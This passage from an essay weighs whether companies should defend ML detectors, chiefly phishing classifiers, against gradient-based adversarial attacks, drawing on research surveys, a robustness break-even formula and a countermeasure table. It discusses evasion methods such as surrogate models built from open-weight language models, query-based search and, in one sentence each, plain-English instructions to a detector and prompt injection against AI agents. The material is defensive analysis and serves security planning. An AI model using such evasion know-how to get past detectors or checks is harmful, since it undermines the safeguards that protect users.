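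An attacker can download an open-weight model, use it as a surrogate for the detector, and compute its gradients exactly. Yahoo's image filter was already public in 2018, when illicit advertisers were disguising their pictures on Chinese social media, but researchers found no sign that the advertisers had exploited it. The opportunity is greater if a company builds its detector on an open-weight language model and the attacker finds out which one, because he would then have a close copy of a large part of the target. But he could also give the detector an instruction in plain English, which would take less effort to try.

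The public record up to mid-2026 shows no clear change in what criminals do. In the July 2026 edition of its catalogue, MITRE still rated optimised attacks on classifiers as demonstrated in tests, with no recorded criminal case. If engineering had been the main obstacle and agents had largely removed it, criminals should by now be using such attacks more often. But investigators would struggle to recognise these attacks, so the lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that other obstacles matter more.

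Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating the human effort behind an attack from the time it takes to write the code, for example by looking at the repository's change history. A security company could have two teams build an optimiser against its own detector, one with a coding agent and one without. The hours each team spent would be more useful than the invented figures of $5,000 and $500.

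## Should defenders still prepare for gradient-based attacks?

Both sides mostly agree that criminals currently rely on simpler methods. They disagree about how much a company should spend defending against an attack that works in laboratories but has never been traced to a criminal. Security companies tend to prepare for the attacks they see, while many researchers test defences against the strongest attacker they can describe. For a phishing detector, the evidence favours defending against simple evasion first, partly because several of the same measures also hinder gradient-based attacks. Gradient-based attacks deserve more attention if outsiders can obtain the model, query it freely or earn a great deal from one success.

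### Likely threats first

Joshua Saxe started the Twitter discussion in which his colleague Konstantin Berlin bet that Sophos would block most published attacks. Saxe explained why adversarial examples were not the Sophos AI team's first concern. Berlin then asked why the company should prioritise them when detectors already missed many attacks that were more common.

Apruzzese and colleagues reach a similar view and argue for four changes in the field. Researchers should state what the attacker knows and can do for every component of a system, not only for the model. They should estimate the resources both attacker and defender need, including people's time. Academics and companies should work together more. Researchers should publish their code, and colleagues who find mistakes in it should learn from them rather than assign blame.

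The position on costs matters most to defenders. Apruzzese and colleagues want designers to first estimate how likely an attack is, given what it would cost and earn the attacker. Designers then combine this likelihood with the damage the attack would do, and compare that risk with the price of a countermeasure. On this view, even a very damaging attack may not justify a countermeasure if nobody is likely to attempt it.

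How much damage an attack does depends on whose losses the designer counts. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of ransomware that gets past a security company's detector. If the customer pays the ransom, the security company may lose nothing, because its contract or insurance protects it. If the customer refuses, the customer may pay the same company to help recover the data. So a security company giving an attack low priority is weak evidence that its customers have little to fear.

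### What a robust model has to earn

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that most applications have no immediate need for robust models, which are models that attackers can't easily push into a wrong answer. Raff works for the security firm CrowdStrike. Engineers usually make a model robust through adversarial training, in which they compute adversarial examples during training and teach the model their correct labels.

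Their argument rests on a break-even calculation. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. The calculation assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. The two models then cost the same when

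$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p = (1-A+z)\big[c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p\big]$$

Writing $k$ for $c_a/c_n$ and solving for $z$ gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

$$z^* = \frac{A\,k\,p}{1 - p + k\,p}$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the acceptable loss of accuracy is $Ap$. In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate ($A$) and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks ($p$), so the robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate. They accept that a successful attack may be far more harmful than an ordinary error. If it is ten times as harmful, the acceptable loss rises from 0.95 to 8.7 percentage points.

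The same calculation works for the 2022 phishing detector. Suppose it analysed 300,000 pages in the month and 200 of them were altered, twice the number the reviewers found in half the queue. Starting from 95 per cent accuracy, a robust model could give up only 0.06 percentage points of accuracy if a missed attack counted the same as an ordinary error, or 5.9 points if it counted 100 times as much.

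Even these figures favor the robust model, because they assume it would handle all 200 pages. A model trained to resist tiny pixel changes may still fail on a blurred or missing logo. $p$ should be the share of all inputs that are attacks the robust model would stop, and nobody knows that share for this detector.

Raff and colleagues also say that training a robust model can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. That seems high for the standard method. If engineers use a ten-step gradient attack to produce each training example, every training step needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one. Apruzzese and colleagues cite two methods from 2019 that need less computation, though they ask whether methods that need little computation in research are also cheap to deploy.

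Raff and colleagues chose the values of $p$ in their article using their own judgement. They put it close to zero for evasion by an attacker who has the model, and call such attacks impractical for a typical company. Yet they class the attack on Cylance's antivirus product as this kind of evasion, and say that robust methods were among the few workable defences. Anyone could buy the product's home edition and reverse-engineer it. Their estimate is reasonable for a model on a company's own servers but not for one that ships to customers.

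### Planning for the worst

Many researchers reject secrecy as a defence. They follow Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A detector that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one who knows less, so its owner doesn't need to guess how much criminals know.

An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues raised this objection. The reviewer accepted defences that hold when the attacker can only send queries, but not defences that work only because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues replied that a defence against all-knowing attackers would be better, but they thought it unfair to reject papers for studying attackers with limited knowledge, who are more likely in practice.

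The reviewer's distinction is also useful to companies, because a company can limit queries to its model and check whether the limit holds, but it can't tell whether somebody has trained a good surrogate model.

Keeping the model secret still gives some protection. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of it succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for attackers who had the model. A 33 per cent success rate might be enough for a phisher. If he uploaded ten versions of a page, each with an independent 33 per cent chance, at least one would get through 98 per cent of the time. His real chance would be lower, because the versions would tend to succeed or fail together.

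Those who prepare for the worst case also expect attackers to adapt once defenders block the easy methods. Criminals do adapt. Spammers distorted their lettering when filters began to read images, and fraudsters put phone numbers in fake invoices. Those who put likely threats first can answer that these attackers moved from one easy method to another. Raff and colleagues nevertheless concede that if a company improves only its standard security and modelling, adversarial attacks will "eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector". They therefore want companies to include robustness in their long-term plans at a minimum, but don't say how a company would know when it had reached that point.

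This concession shows a weakness in the break-even formula, which treats $p$ as fixed. Attackers choose a method partly based on whether others work, so $p$ may be low today only because simpler attacks succeed. A company that stops those attacks should expect $p$ to rise and should repeat the calculation.

Battista Biggio made a more practical case in his replies to Saxe and Berlin. He agreed that mathematical limits on the size of a change are of little use for malware. But he thought that a program that searches through realistic edits could find blind spots even in a complex system, and that such work makes attacks harder. His argument applies even if criminals don't use optimisation. The search program by Montaruli and colleagues evaded detectors that a simple edit barely affected, and a detector's owner would want to know about that weakness regardless of who ran the program.

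Apruzzese and colleagues consider it appropriate for academic research to assume attackers with perfect knowledge, and Raff and colleagues value research on powerful attackers for what it reveals about how models learn. Both groups object to companies paying for the resulting defences before needing them.

### What practitioners say

Surveys from 2020 to 2022 found little preparation. Kumar and others interviewed 28 organisations in 2020. Most did not know how to respond to attacks on machine learning, and they worried most about poisoning. Raff and colleagues report that only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to building robust models. In 2021, Boenisch and others found low awareness of security among practitioners, though later papers give the sample as either 72 or 83 people. Bieringer and others interviewed 15 practitioners for a study published in 2022 and found evidence of rudimentary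 attacks.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, collected anonymous questionnaires from 139 practitioners, many contacted directly through online communities. Some reported evasion or poisoning, but the group seemed more worried about ordinary security problems such as access control. The answers can't show whether any attacker used gradients. Participants also confused deliberate attacks with accidental failures, so some of the reported attacks may have been accidents.

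Only 29 per cent of participants said they knew about adversarial machine learning, and those who did tended to worry more about individual attacks. This suggests that some of the low concern comes from unfamiliarity. But participants who dismissed an attack often said that their application or deployment made it infeasible, which is a sound reason if they were right.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners how much access outsiders had to their AI models. Companies generally let outsiders both query a model and see its output, or do neither. Every attack the team considered was possible in at least one case, but research on query-based evasion assumed more queries than companies usually allow.

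The practitioners' datasets also often had fewer features than research datasets, so an attacker would usually have to make larger changes, as in the toy model.

The newest survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), is much weaker. It covers 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. It reports that those with a cybersecurity background were more concerned about attacks, while a machine learning background made no significant difference. However, the survey ran six tests on these 12 people, and after a standard correction for multiple tests, only the result for a privacy background remains significant. Despite its date, the survey is little evidence of what practitioners think in 2026.

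### Gartner's forecast for 2022

Gartner's 2020 forecast is often cited as a reason to prepare, in at least two versions. Apruzzese and colleagues took theirs from an article on the Forbes website, which said that 30 per cent of cyberattacks would involve data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?* (Hiter, 2021) also applies the figure to all cyberattacks. But the software company BMC quotes Gartner as forecasting 30 per cent of all *AI* cyberattacks. VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* uses the same narrower wording, though it omits the date, so the narrower version is probably closer to the original.

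The forecast was wrong by a wide margin if it was about all cyberattacks. The comparison with 11,497 reported incidents in the section on databases tests only that interpretation.

The narrower version of Gartner's forecast can't be graded fairly because there is no agreed count of AI cyberattacks. Without the PyTorch incident, Tuovinen and Halunen's list has five incidents, of which one was poisoning and two involved altered posts or videos. Those three make up 60 per cent, twice the share Gartner forecast. But the list excludes ordinary attacks on AI systems, such as those using stolen passwords, and including them would lower the share. None of the five involved a documented use of gradients, so the narrower forecast could be right without being a reason to expect gradient attacks.

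A later Gartner survey, reported by VentureBeat, found that 41 per cent of organisations had experienced an AI security incident. Of these incidents, 60 per cent were data compromises by insiders and 27 per cent were malicious attacks on AI infrastructure. These categories don't show which methods the attackers used, so we can't tell from them whether any of the attacks were gradient-based.

Gartner (2026) now expects that by 2029, over half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit weak access control and prompt injection. Checking that forecast will again require a count of all successful attacks on AI agents.

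### What researchers have tested

A company deciding whether to buy a defence would want evidence from systems like its own, but research published between 2019 and 2021 contained little. Apruzzese and colleagues went through 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences in those years and selected 88 on attacks on machine learning or defences against those attacks.

| Feature of the 88 papers | Share |
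|---|---|
| Considered only deep learning | 89% |
| Used image data | 63% |
| Studied evasion | 52% |
| Did not mention costs | 27% |
| Experimented on real systems | 20% |
| Built more of the system than a model | 20% |
| Studied malware, phishing or intrusion detection | 5% |

None of the real systems was hidden from outsiders the way Facebook's spam defences are. An attack or defence that works in these papers may therefore fail on a web-page detector built from decision trees, which have no useful gradient.

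The share of papers using images fell from over 75 per cent in 2019 to about 50 per cent in 2021, while the share that published no code fell from 75 to 35 per cent. The review ends in 2021, so it can't show whether research has become more practical since. It also leaves out machine-learning conferences, where researchers may pay even less attention to complete security systems.

### Measures against simple and computed evasion

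The table gives the likely effect of several measures on a phishing detector, judged from how the attacks work.

| Measure | Simple evasion | Computed evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Several checks that rely on different evidence, including the web address | Helps | Helps, since fooling one model is not enough |
| Retraining on new logos and on pages from triage | Helps | Makes surrogate models go out of date |
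| Training on blurred, cropped and stretched logos | Helps | Helps if the attacker optimises those same edits |
| A model whose score can't fall when content is added | Stops padding | Stops padding |
| Auditing pages that the detector allowed | Finds missed pages | Finds missed pages, but rarely the method |
| Getting past cloaking | Helps | Little effect |
| Hiding scores and limiting queries | Slows trial and error | Hinders gradient estimation, but not surrogates |
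| Keeping the model's weights secret | Little effect | Forces the attacker to use queries or a surrogate |
| Adversarial training on tiny pixel changes | Little effect | Helps against such changes |

A model whose score can't fall when content is added is worth explaining, because it works however the attacker chose the content. Suppose that every feature counts something suspicious and that no weight is negative:

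$$z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b, \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

Adding content never lowers the counts, so it can't lower the logit $z$. The toy model from the first section lacks this protection because it uses the *share* of outside links, which falls when a phisher adds internal ones. If it used the number of outside links instead, adding 50 hidden internal links would not lower $z$.

Raff and colleagues cite malware detectors that follow this principle when discussing the Cylance case, in which attackers added harmless text. But a phishing model built this way must ignore evidence that a page is harmless, which may cause more false alarms. A phisher can also still delete or blur a logo.

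Raff and colleagues recommend several measures outside the model, but some are poorly suited to phishing. One is to require a credit card before users can see a model's predictions. Phishers may have plenty of stolen cards, and a phishing detector must examine the pages they publish anyway. Another is to retrain the model every quarter so that attacks expire. Retraining would make an attacker's surrogate model less accurate, but the median phishing campaign lasts less than a day.

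Their proposal to audit random predictions is more useful because the results can be used to estimate $p$, the missing number in their formula. If analysts examine 900 random pages that the detector allowed and find no attacks, $p$ is probably below about 0.33 per cent. In that case, with equal costs and 95 per cent accuracy, the company should give up at most about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy for a robust model.

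Other specialists also favour protecting the whole system. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues) draws on a security evaluation of a widely deployed product to propose short-term measures for companies. Litan (2022), a Gartner analyst, recommended both a full set of conventional security controls and training models to tolerate adversarial inputs, but a company with a limited budget still has to decide which to pay for first.

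### When gradient attacks deserve more priority

Defenders have the clearest reason for concern when a model's weights are public, because an attacker can then refine adversarial examples in private. The same applies to models inside products that customers can take apart. A company that builds its detector on an open-weight model should assume that attackers can find out which model it used.

Unlimited queries are almost as serious if the detector returns exact scores, because a search program can use those scores to evade it without gradients. The owner should therefore defend against automated search in general, starting with hiding the scores and slowing repeated submissions.

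A successful attack on a valuable target can pay for the attacker's specialists and tools. Raff and colleagues would give priority to governments and their suppliers, high-reward targets such as banks, and companies whose models other companies build into their products. But attackers don't necessarily use gradients against valuable targets. The criminals who took $77 million through a Chinese tax system hijacked a camera feed. Raff and colleagues suggest that fingerprints, or in-person registration followed by a cryptographic key, would have protected that system better than facial recognition.

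Attackers also gain more from gradients when they can control the input precisely and the system has few checks besides the model. Someone posting a banned picture can adjust every pixel, but a phisher has to produce a working page at an address that other checks can examine. Preparing for gradient-based attacks should therefore be a higher priority for an image filter that alone decides whether to publish a picture than for a phishing detector with several components.

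A company can decide which attacks to prioritise by testing its detector against both simple edits and an optimiser. If the simple edits work nearly as well as the optimiser, it should defend against the edits first. If the edits mostly fail and the optimiser succeeds, optimised attacks are the more urgent problem, even if no criminal has yet used one.

Phishers can study Chrome's classifier, but they have little reason to optimise pages against it while it misses most phishing pages. If Google improved it to catch 90 per cent of them, Google would have much more reason to worry about computed attacks.
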